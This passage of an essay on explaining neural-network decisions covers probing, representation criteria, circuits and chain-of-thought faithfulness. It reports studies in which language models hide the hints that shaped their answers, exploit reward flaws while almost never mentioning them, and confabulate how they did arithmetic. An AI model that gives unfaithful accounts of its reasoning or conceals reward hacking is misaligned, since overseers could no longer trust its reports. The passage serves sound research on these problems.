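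Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this kind of explanation to networks that help to decide on parole, loans and medical treatment. He asks what people need to know to judge whether such a decision was justified. When a town council limits the height of buildings, people ask what the majority believed and wanted, for instance that tall buildings would spoil the parks and that the parks were worth protecting. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. He argues that a network that takes over a human decision should normally have to meet the same standard. Human brains, like networks, are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, so it would be odd to demand a complete account only from the machine.

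Zerilli also argues that an explanation by beliefs and desires is short enough to understand and lets people predict what the system will do with new cases. Both properties matter, because a perfect simulation of a network would predict its outputs without helping anyone understand them, and a short explanation that predicted nothing might be false. If an explanation has both, he doesn't require it to match the network's internal states.

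In his parole example, a network receives 80 facts about a prisoner, which count as its beliefs about the case. The generalisations it learned in training count as its background beliefs. If one of these is that prisoners over 21 whose offences score above 8 for seriousness are high-risk, we could predict that an 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 and a record of good behaviour would get a low score. If the network "believed" that Hispanic heritage indicated criminality, that alone would be grounds for challenging its decision.

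Zerilli also uses an example from the paper that introduced LIME, a method which showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. He says the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, saw snow in the picture and concluded that the animal was a wolf. Anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason. But "it labels animals as wolves when there is snow" is just as informative and doesn't mention beliefs. Zerilli accepts this, and says that explanations without beliefs and desires are equally good if they are as brief and predict as well. So the example supports short, predictive explanations more than explanations by reasons.

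Zerilli's standard of prediction also allows errors that matter. Suppose a parole network never receives a prisoner's race but uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in its data. Zerilli says an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. Such an explanation wouldn't be enough for the auditor in Zednik's loan example, who has to find out which factor the system uses.

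Another of his examples is weaker than he suggests. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple classifier using two facts, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as a real risk tool that used 137 variables. He cites their study as showing that those two facts were enough to predict the tool's scores. That doesn't follow, because two classifiers can both be right about 65% of the time and be wrong about different people.

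Zerilli recognises that people sometimes need to look deeper, such as when repairing a system that malfunctions. He also assumes that the networks he has in mind, which sort cases based on labelled examples, are not sophisticated enough to have hidden motives. A human parole officer, by contrast, may have a secret connection to a prisoner. This assumption about networks is reasonable for one that only produces a risk score, but much less secure for a language model, which can also produce a justification for its answer.

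### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any view on which the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. It could discuss chess or grief as well as any person, but it would only be looking up entries in a list. Block concluded that the machine would not be intelligent, and therefore that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

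Nobody could build this machine. If the person could choose between just 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the last turn alone would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who needed only a machine that was possible in principle. But it does limit what his example can show about evidence. If no actual machine can hold a long, open-ended conversation by looking it up, then such a conversation rules out that particular explanation. (Whether language models are themselves a kind of look-up table is a different dispute.)

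Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a machine with the same input-output architecture as a human brain would have a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever its internal structure. Others say that the answers Block's machine gives show the intelligence of the programmers who chose them.

Cappelen and Dever could instead agree that Block's machine doesn't reason about the race. They mention memorising the answers in advance as one way to answer correctly without reasoning, and they allow contrary evidence to override their presumption in favour of reasoning. But then internal evidence can count against an explanation. Someone who looked inside and found "36" stored next to the puzzle would have a good reason to withdraw the explanation. New puzzles could expose memorisation too, so the evidence need not always come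 from inside, but it would be strange to reject it when it does.

### Do people have an advantage that networks lack?

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) criticises a study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They drew on psychological research about intelligence, gave the model a wide range of tasks, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski argues that their method can't support this conclusion, because tests for children and animals rely on background knowledge that we lack for language models.

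When a child passes a test, we infer that she thought about it in something like the way an adult would. The behaviour alone doesn't justify this inference, but we also know that children and adults have similar brains and a common evolutionary history. We have similar but weaker evidence about crows. A language model doesn't have a brain like ours or share our evolutionary history, and it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Grzankowski claims that a test good enough for children may therefore not be good enough for a language model, though he does not say that intelligence must be biological or human-like.

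People understood one another long before anyone had heard of evolution or seen a brain scan, as a defender of Cappelen and Dever could point out in reply. But they did know that other people were born, grew up and got hurt as they did, and their inferences could be reliable because human beings share a design, even if they knew nothing about it. Language models learned from our texts, which could be called a shared history, but this makes the inference harder, because training on human explanations would produce human-sounding explanations whether or not the underlying process was similar.

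Grzankowski also discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied the conditions and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. He was picking up unintended cues from people's behaviour. The case shows that it matters how an answer comes about, and that careful experiments on behaviour can reveal this without examining the brain.

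Grzankowski thinks that flexible behaviour is not enough either. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then starts answering them. Unlike Block's machine, the octopus has no script, but Grzankowski thinks it still lacks sensitivity to meaning. To have that, it would need to respond to the signal for "coconut" at least partly because of what the signal means. He adopts Fred Dretske's account of how this is possible, in which an internal state comes to guide behaviour because it indicates something in the surroundings. Looking inside a model could then provide evidence that it has such states, and he thinks early work on small models already provides some.

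This does not refute the behavioural approach, because someone may reject the requirement or think that the octopus understands more than Bender and Koller allow. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Explaining a single answer depends less on those disagreements. The explanation "It answered 36 because it worked out the number of pairs" implies that the number of pairs played a part in producing the answer, which may be false even if the model has a mind.

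### Asking the model for its reasons

We often find out why people did something by asking them, and language models will also answer that question. Many now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Cappelen and Dever regard Claude's written steps for the race puzzle as good but not conclusive evidence of how it reached the answer, since the steps may have played no part. Researchers have tested how often stated reasons are faithful by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

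Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition, the right answer in the prompt's worked examples was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer and said they were curious to hear what the model thought. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

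The model's explanations changed to suit its answers. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Without the cue, the model said yes, explaining that "eighteen" referred to the 18-yard box. With the cue, it said no, explaining that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in some other sport. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the second doesn't mention the cue, which is what changed the answer.

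These models are now old, and later ones learn to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and R1 in 39%. For hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain why it left out the hint.

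The same group trained models in settings where an exploitable flaw revealed which answer would earn a reward. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Zerilli's assumption of sincerity isn't safe for models like these. It can fail even if they have no motive to deceive, because their training rewarded the answers and not the accuracy of the reasons.

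Tests that use hints may make chains of thought look less informative than they are in other situations. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to do a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that chains of thought are much more informative when a task can't be done without them. That is a reason to trust them more on hard problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will remain readable. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning its written reasoning was less useful for detecting what the model was doing.

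People give unfaithful reasons too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A supporter of equal treatment could argue that language models are therefore no worse than we are, but the psychologists discovered the shoppers' mistake by not relying on what they said. Turpin's and Chen's groups found the models' omissions in the same way, by changing the inputs, so a stated reason can be shown to be incomplete without looking inside.

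### Carrying the one

In other cases, the inputs and outputs don't show whether the stated reason is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced the calculation with a more readable stand-in for the model, then intervened on the model itself to check their findings.

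Researchers found that the network added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer by combining activity for a number near 36 with activity for a number near 60, which gave a total of around 92. Another dealt only with the last digits, and determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

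When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The explanation was plausible, since this method correctly adds 36 and 59, but unfaithful, since the tracing found no such sequence of steps.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Learning to predict the right totals in its training texts favoured any internal procedure that produced them, while learning to predict what people write about sums favoured descriptions of carrying. The training didn't require these descriptions to match the procedure. A person who adds 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 can also recite the school method, but she can usually tell which method she used.

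Cappelen and Dever could reasonably welcome part of this result. The sceptic in their example said that there was nothing inside but linear algebra, but the tracing found intermediate steps that people can describe, such as working out that the total ends in 5, so the answer does seem to have been more than a guess. They could add that the model follows the rules of arithmetic in their sense, because its training corrected it against sums that obeyed them. However, "I carried the 1" is a claim about a procedure, and following the rules of arithmetic doesn't make it true. In this case, looking inside the model provided the evidence both that it had worked out the answer and that its account of how it did so was wrong.

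The same study found that similar-looking chains of thought could come from different processes. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. If the user claimed to have got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and the answer was 4. Tracing indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 = 4. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it also wrote 0.8, but tracing showed that it had calculated the root. These are a few examples from one model, and they depend on a tracing method that has errors.

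### Can a model report its own internal states?

Stated reasons would be more trustworthy if a model could observe its own activations and describe them. A correct report isn't enough to show that it can, because the model may have inferred the report from the conversation or from training texts that describe how such systems usually work. In a second 2025 study, on introspection, Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the model's activations and asking it whether it noticed.

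Lindsey first recorded how a layer's activations differed between text involving a concept and other text. For "all capitals", the comparison was between a passage in capital letters and the same passage in ordinary type. Lindsey then added that difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, in which the model had been told this might happen, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In some runs, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words.

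Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of runs when it was injected at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 control runs with no injection, the model never claimed to detect one, so the ability seems to exist but is unreliable.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply to a sentence about a painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally apologised and called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal state to judge what it intended. It also shows how easily a model can produce a false reason for something it didn't choose.

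Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiments on large open models in 2026. They distinguished detecting that a model's state has been altered from identifying the content of the alteration, since a correct report requires both. They found evidence that the models had some direct access to the fact of a change but couldn't reliably identify its content. The models' guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple, whatever the injected concept was. Similarly, a person can sense that something in a room has changed without being able to tell what.

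Explanation by reasons depends on identifying the content. A report that something unusual has happened could be a useful warning to an engineer, but an applicant couldn't learn from it whether her income or her address had counted against her. In these experiments, only the researchers who had inserted the concept could say for certain which one it was.

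## When does activity inside a network represent something?

The researcher who injected "bread" into Claude's activations knew what he had put there. In ordinary use nobody injects anything, so someone who wants to explain an output by what the network represents first has to find out which patterns of activations represent anything, and then what each of them represents.

In its loose sense, "representation" covers any intermediate activation, so showing that a network represents something would be trivial. The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 2017 that a representation is then just anything that plays a causal part in the processing, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". The claim that a network represents fur can help explain why it labelled a photograph "dog" only if that claim could turn out to be false.

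### Two sets of criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) imagines a case in which BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it means for BERT to represent a word as a verb.

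Harding gives three criteria. The information criterion requires a pattern of activations to carry information about the property, here the part of speech. (The pattern consists of the vectors that one part of the network produces across all the task's inputs, because a single vector is informative only by comparison with others.) The use criterion requires the network to use that information to perform its task. The misrepresentation criterion requires that the vector for a particular input could in principle indicate the wrong part of speech, as the vector for "waltzes" did if the researcher is right.

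Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the feature (information), the system can exploit that information (exploitability), exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature (behaviour), and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour (role). Yetman illustrates the conditions with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a driver can use that information to navigate. Someone who could only use the map to mop up milk would not be exploiting that information. The driver's behaviour is robust because small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. The map also carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink because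 nothing the driver does depends on that information.

Harding's use criterion largely overlaps with Yetman's behaviour and role criteria, but they differ in how general a representation has to be. Harding asks whether a pattern represents a property relative to one task, while Yetman wants the representation to help explain behaviour on every task where the feature matters, as a map helps explain how a driver gets between any two points in a city.

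Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether an account of representation should include misrepresentation. Harding includes it because explanations should cover a network's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if she stays on them.

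Both examples are convincing, but they are consistent with the criterion as Harding states it. She says that misrepresentation typically, but not always, worsens performance, and she requires only that error be possible. The map with the wrong side streets meets that requirement. Her criterion also helps an engineer investigating the waltzes, because it distinguishes a network that represented the word wrongly from one that represented it correctly but went wrong in a later step.

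### How much information a unit carries

Harding and Yetman both define information as mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when we learn another. For a property Z and an activation R it is

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

The entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) is the average uncertainty about the property, in bits. H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation.

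Take 100 images, of which 50 show cats, and a unit that fires for 45 of the cats and for 5 of the other images. Before we look at the unit, an image is as likely to show a cat as not, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the unit fires, the probability of a cat is 45/50 = 0.9, and if it stays silent the probability is 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

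The unit therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about "cat".

Now suppose that a second unit fires for exactly the same images, but every weight leading out of it is zero. It also carries 0.53 bits about the presence of a cat, but the rest of the network receives none of that information, so deleting the unit wouldn't change any output. The second unit meets the information criterion and fails the use criterion, so it doesn't represent cats. Mutual information is also symmetrical, as Yetman notes. The presence of a cat carries 0.53 bits about the unit, yet nobody would say that the cat represents the unit.

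### What a probe can and cannot show

Counting works for one unit that is either on or off. A layer may have thousands of units with continuous activations, so researchers estimate the information it carries by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations. For example, to learn whether the first hidden layer of a translation network carries information about the input language, they run English and French sentences through the network, train the probe to predict each sentence's language from the layer's activations alone, and test it on new sentences.

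*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows how a probe's result relates to mutual information. A probe's average error in bits, its cross-entropy, can't be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activity is known. Subtracting that error from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe that gave an 80% probability of "cat" when the first unit fired, and 20% when it didn't, would have an average error of 0.52 bits. This would show that the unit carries at least 0.48 bits, slightly less than the true 0.53.

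A probe's high accuracy can mislead in several ways. Belinkov (2021) says in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that what follows from a successful probe is "less obvious" than the procedure itself. For example, the probe may have learned the task on its own. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training a probe to predict those labels too. The network can't have learned labels that researchers made up afterwards, so a probe that does well on this control task must have memorised which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang judge a probe by the gap between its scores on the real task and the control task.

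Pimentel and colleagues think this worry rests on a confusion. No calculation on a sentence can add information about it, so BERT's activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. If the aim is to measure information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. For 11 languages, they also estimated how much information BERT's activations give about each word's part of speech, and how much the word's identity alone gives. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can score well on this task without learning much about what BERT computes from the context.

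In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) draw a different conclusion from the same mathematics. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can't extract it. They therefore measure usable information, which is the information that a limited class of functions, such as linear ones, can extract. By this measure, a network can make information usable that wasn't usable before. They give one probe a word's original vector and another probe the same vector plus a deeper layer's activations. The difference between the probes' scores measures how much usable information the deeper layer adds. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, part-of-speech information that the original word vectors lacked remained usable in much deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

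Usable information is the better measure of what a network represents, because a later layer can't use what it can't extract. Harding and Yetman favour small, simple probes for this reason. In Yetman's comparison, if a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult can too, but a child's failure is weak evidence about what an adult could do. A successful linear probe, however, shows only that the later layers could read the information if they had suitable weights. With their actual weights, they may not use it, just as the network didn't use the second cat unit.

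A probe may also track something that is only correlated with the property. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy ranged from 72% to 97%, which suggested that the model represented truth. But accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Yetman answers, correctly, that activations correlated with a stand-in for truth still carry information about truth, if only indirectly. However, an explanation that mentioned truth would make wrong predictions about negated statements.

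### Testing use

Researchers test whether a network uses information about a property by changing its activations and observing the output. Harding specifies that the change should reduce the information about that property, as measured by every simple probe that can read it, while leaving the readings of probes for other properties roughly the same. If the network was using the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way.

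The last requirement matters because almost any damage makes a network worse at something. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that the model had been using the number of the subject.

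Leaving other properties alone is difficult because the same activations can carry information about many things at once. An edit meant to alter only the information about a noun's number might also scramble information about the sentence's structure, which could make the output worse. Harding admits that nobody can check every other property. She recommends checking those that appear in some plausible rival explanation, which takes little compute because training another probe doesn't require running the network again.

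An edit that doesn't change the network's output is also hard to interpret. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Both were causes, but preventing only one would not have saved the house. Networks often contain this kind of redundancy. An engineer can test for it by rerunning the same input with each candidate removed separately, then with both removed.

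### A network that learned Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues provided the standard test case in 2023, when they trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3. In this two-player game on an 8×8 board, a player must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board.

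At its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. The group then trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and tested it on ordinary games. 99.98% of its moves were legal, so it can't have been relying only on sequences it had memorised. In Yetman's terms, this is the robust behaviour that needs explaining.

On the information criterion, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Li's nonlinear probes identified squares as black, white or blank from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Linear probes failed, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe succeeds if it sorts the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

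Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" helps because a disc's colour depends on two facts together. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. No linear function can compute "both or neither" from two yes-or-no quantities. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, so both probes tested for practically the same information, but that information is easy to read from the network only as "mine" and "yours".

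Goldstein and Levinstein object to the probing result on the grounds that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from them. This is much less likely for a linear probe, but editing the activations answers the objection more directly. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then one of your discs, then one of mine. I may play on the empty square because that traps your disc. If an edit flips your disc to "mine", there is nothing left to trap, so the network should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal.

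Nanda's group made such edits by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. According to Yetman, the network's predictions then matched the edited board instead of the one the moves had produced. This result satisfies the use criterion and Yetman's role condition, and it is hard to explain if the board exists only in the probe.

The same experiment bears on misrepresentation. After an edit, the network chooses moves that would be legal if the board matched the edit, which is what we would expect of a system acting on a false representation. Harding's test does the reverse. Researchers would take a position where the network makes an illegal move, correct the board state encoded in its activations, and see whether the move becomes legal. Because the network's success rate is 99.99%, they would have few mistakes to test. Her standard for a clean edit would also require probes for the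 other 63 squares to give much the same readings as before.

Nanda also found that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network can do well by knowing only which squares are empty. The explanation that the network chose a move because it represented the board in a certain way may therefore be true of the tenth move but false of the fiftieth.

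The Othello network still satisfies the criteria about as well as anything could, but the game makes this unusually easy. Every sequence of moves produces exactly one board, which a short program can calculate, so researchers know what each probe should find. No such program exists for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

### Unspoken words in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to look for representations in Claude without choosing a property beforehand. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its activations would alter the final layer's activations, both at the same word and at later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix Claude uses to turn final activations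 into scores for words, ranks words by how strongly those activations dispose the model to say them, now or later. The researchers named the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes.

The lens needs no labelled examples, and it gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the layer's activations. Researchers can swap two words by measuring how far the activations extend in each word's direction and exchanging the two amounts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When researchers swap "spider" for "ant", Claude answers 6.

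The researchers tried swaps on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. To test whether the "ant" direction worked only because it contained a little of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept to reach the answer.

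This is good evidence of information and use, but there is weaker evidence that Yetman's more general requirement is met, that a representation should support behaviour across many tasks. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent, as expected if it uses the same representation to answer all these questions. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same type of swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words don't match the representation it uses for them.

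Another experiment shows the difference between containing information and using it within one model. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, though only two depended on it.

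A probe would have found the language in all four cases and suggested the same explanation for each. But it is false that Claude wrote Spanish because this direction represented the passage as Spanish, although the same kind of explanation is true of its answer about the author. Claude must also encode the language in some other form, which it uses to keep writing. The result supports Harding's practice of tying a representation to a task. Yetman is right that we want representations to explain many kinds of behaviour, but researchers have to find out by experiment which kinds a given representation explains.

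The researchers also built an ordinary probe direction for each unspoken concept and split it in two. One part, which they could rebuild from a few of the lens's word directions, accounted for only 10–15% of the probe direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the word directions. Most of the information the probe picked up therefore had little to do with how Claude reached its answer.

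The swaps also show that these states can be wrong, since after a swap Claude reports that a Spanish text is in French. But the swaps themselves cause these errors, so they don't show whether misrepresentation causes any of Claude's ordinary mistakes. They also don't fully meet Harding's standard for a clean edit. A swap changes nothing at right angles to the two directions, but the directions for different words overlap, so exchanging "spider" and "ant" will also shift the readings for some related words.

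In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers worked for the company that makes the model, although they received questions from outside while writing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

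### What fixes the content

Gurnee's group labelled a direction "spider" because it raises the score of that word. It might represent the animal or only the word. In another of their examples, Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and gave the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Such a direction evidently does more than prepare the model to write an English word, but the example doesn't establish what it represents.

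Philosophers have three main ideas about what gives an internal state its content. The first is that a state represents what causes it or what it carries information about, as smoke indicates fire. This idea is too broad, because a unit that responds to cats also carries information about whiskers and probably about sofas.

Theories of function hold that a state represents only what it has the function of carrying information about, and that it acquires this function through natural selection or learning. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that an internal state represents when it stands in an exploitable relation to the world and takes part in an internal process that serves some task. In a neural network, gradient descent could be the learning process that gives states their functions. It strengthened the Othello network's tracking of discs because this improved the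 network's predictions, while the colour of the printed board made no difference to them.

According to structural theories, internal states represent things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as a map matches a city. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something like this in 2022. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, against about 13% by chance. They then reassigned all the names in a way that kept the distances between colours the same, and the model scored 36%. It seems to have relied on how the colours were arranged, since it is very unlikely to have memorised the new pairs. But the result also reveals a weakness in purely structural theories, because if a rearranged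 set of colours has the same structure as the original, structure alone can't determine which point stands for orange.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the conditions of all the leading theories of representation, and so represent the world whichever of those theories is right. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, is more doubtful. It points out that most current systems have no direct causal contact with the things they are supposed to represent, because they learn from texts and photographs that people made. It also questions whether their training is the kind of learning that can give a state a function. Even if it is, training might have selected states for matching what people say about the world rather than the world itself. The states would then represent human descriptions, and explaining a model's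 behaviour by its representations would be different from explaining an animal's behaviour that way.

According to Harding's summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023, that a model can represent more than language if its task itself involves the world, and that training after a model has learned to predict text encourages such tasks. If people reward a model for correct answers, for example, its success depends on the facts as well as on what is usually written about them. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole system as a model in the scientific sense and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined. This leaves open what particular activations represent, because a system that represents a class of texts could still contain states that track spiders.

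For many explanations, it makes no difference whether an internal state represents the world or what people write about it. "The model said 8 because it had represented the animal as a spider" predicts the same effect of swapping that representation for another in either case. The distinction matters when the texts are wrong. Suppose a model says that people use only a tenth of their brains, a myth often repeated in print. If the state behind that answer is about brains, the model has misrepresented them. If it is about what people write, the state is accurate, and the mistake was to treat a common saying as an answer to a question about brains.

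## How is an explanation in terms of internal representations built and tested?

Even if a direction in Claude's activations represents spiders, an explanation of how Claude gets from a question about webs to the answer 8 also has to include the other representations involved and how each one affects the next. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task, and much of mechanistic interpretability consists of finding and testing circuits.

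### How a network detects curves

Researchers first choose a behaviour to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the work into four steps: divide the network into components, describe each component, work out how the components interact to produce the behaviour, and check the result by intervention. Rabiza describes much the same procedure in terms from the philosophy of biology. Decomposition breaks a mechanism into parts and operations, and localisation matches each operation to the part that performs it. In recomposition, an optional last stage, researchers build a working model from what they have learned.

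Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate these steps with work by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah's group wanted to explain how the network detects curves. For each unit in the first five layers, they generated the image that activated it most strongly. They labelled the units and sorted them into families, such as units for lines or for colour contrasts. Then they followed the weights back from the curve units towards the pixels. Units that respond to edges at a particular angle feed units for rough lines, which feed units for cleaner lines and early curves, and these feed the curve units. This one-sentence description covers a circuit with about 50,000 weights.

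The image that activates a unit most is weak evidence of what the unit represents, as Cappelen and Dever's example of the dog's snout showed. Olah's group therefore checked the units' responses to ordinary photographs. The units might still have been detecting particular curved objects, so the group also tested them on artificial curves, and they responded regardless of colour or fill. One researcher then followed the explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and its units responded to images much as the originals did. The handmade circuit would probably not have worked at all if the account of how lines combine into curves had been badly wrong, although two circuits can respond alike and still work differently, as networks A and B do on zeros and ones.

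### Superposition

The curve units were convenient to study because each one corresponded to a single feature. But many units respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

Take a layer whose activations are just two numbers, which may be negative, and which has to store three features: fur, wheels and handwriting. The network can give each feature a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

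fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), handwriting = (−0.5, −0.87).

A photograph with only fur in it produces the vector (1, 0). A later unit can detect a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights. The fur unit then gets 1 and the other two get −0.5, which the rectified linear function turns into 0, so the later layer correctly detects only fur. If the photograph shows both fur and wheels, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the units for fur and wheels each output 0.5 instead of 1. If it shows all three features, the directions cancel out and every unit outputs 0. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

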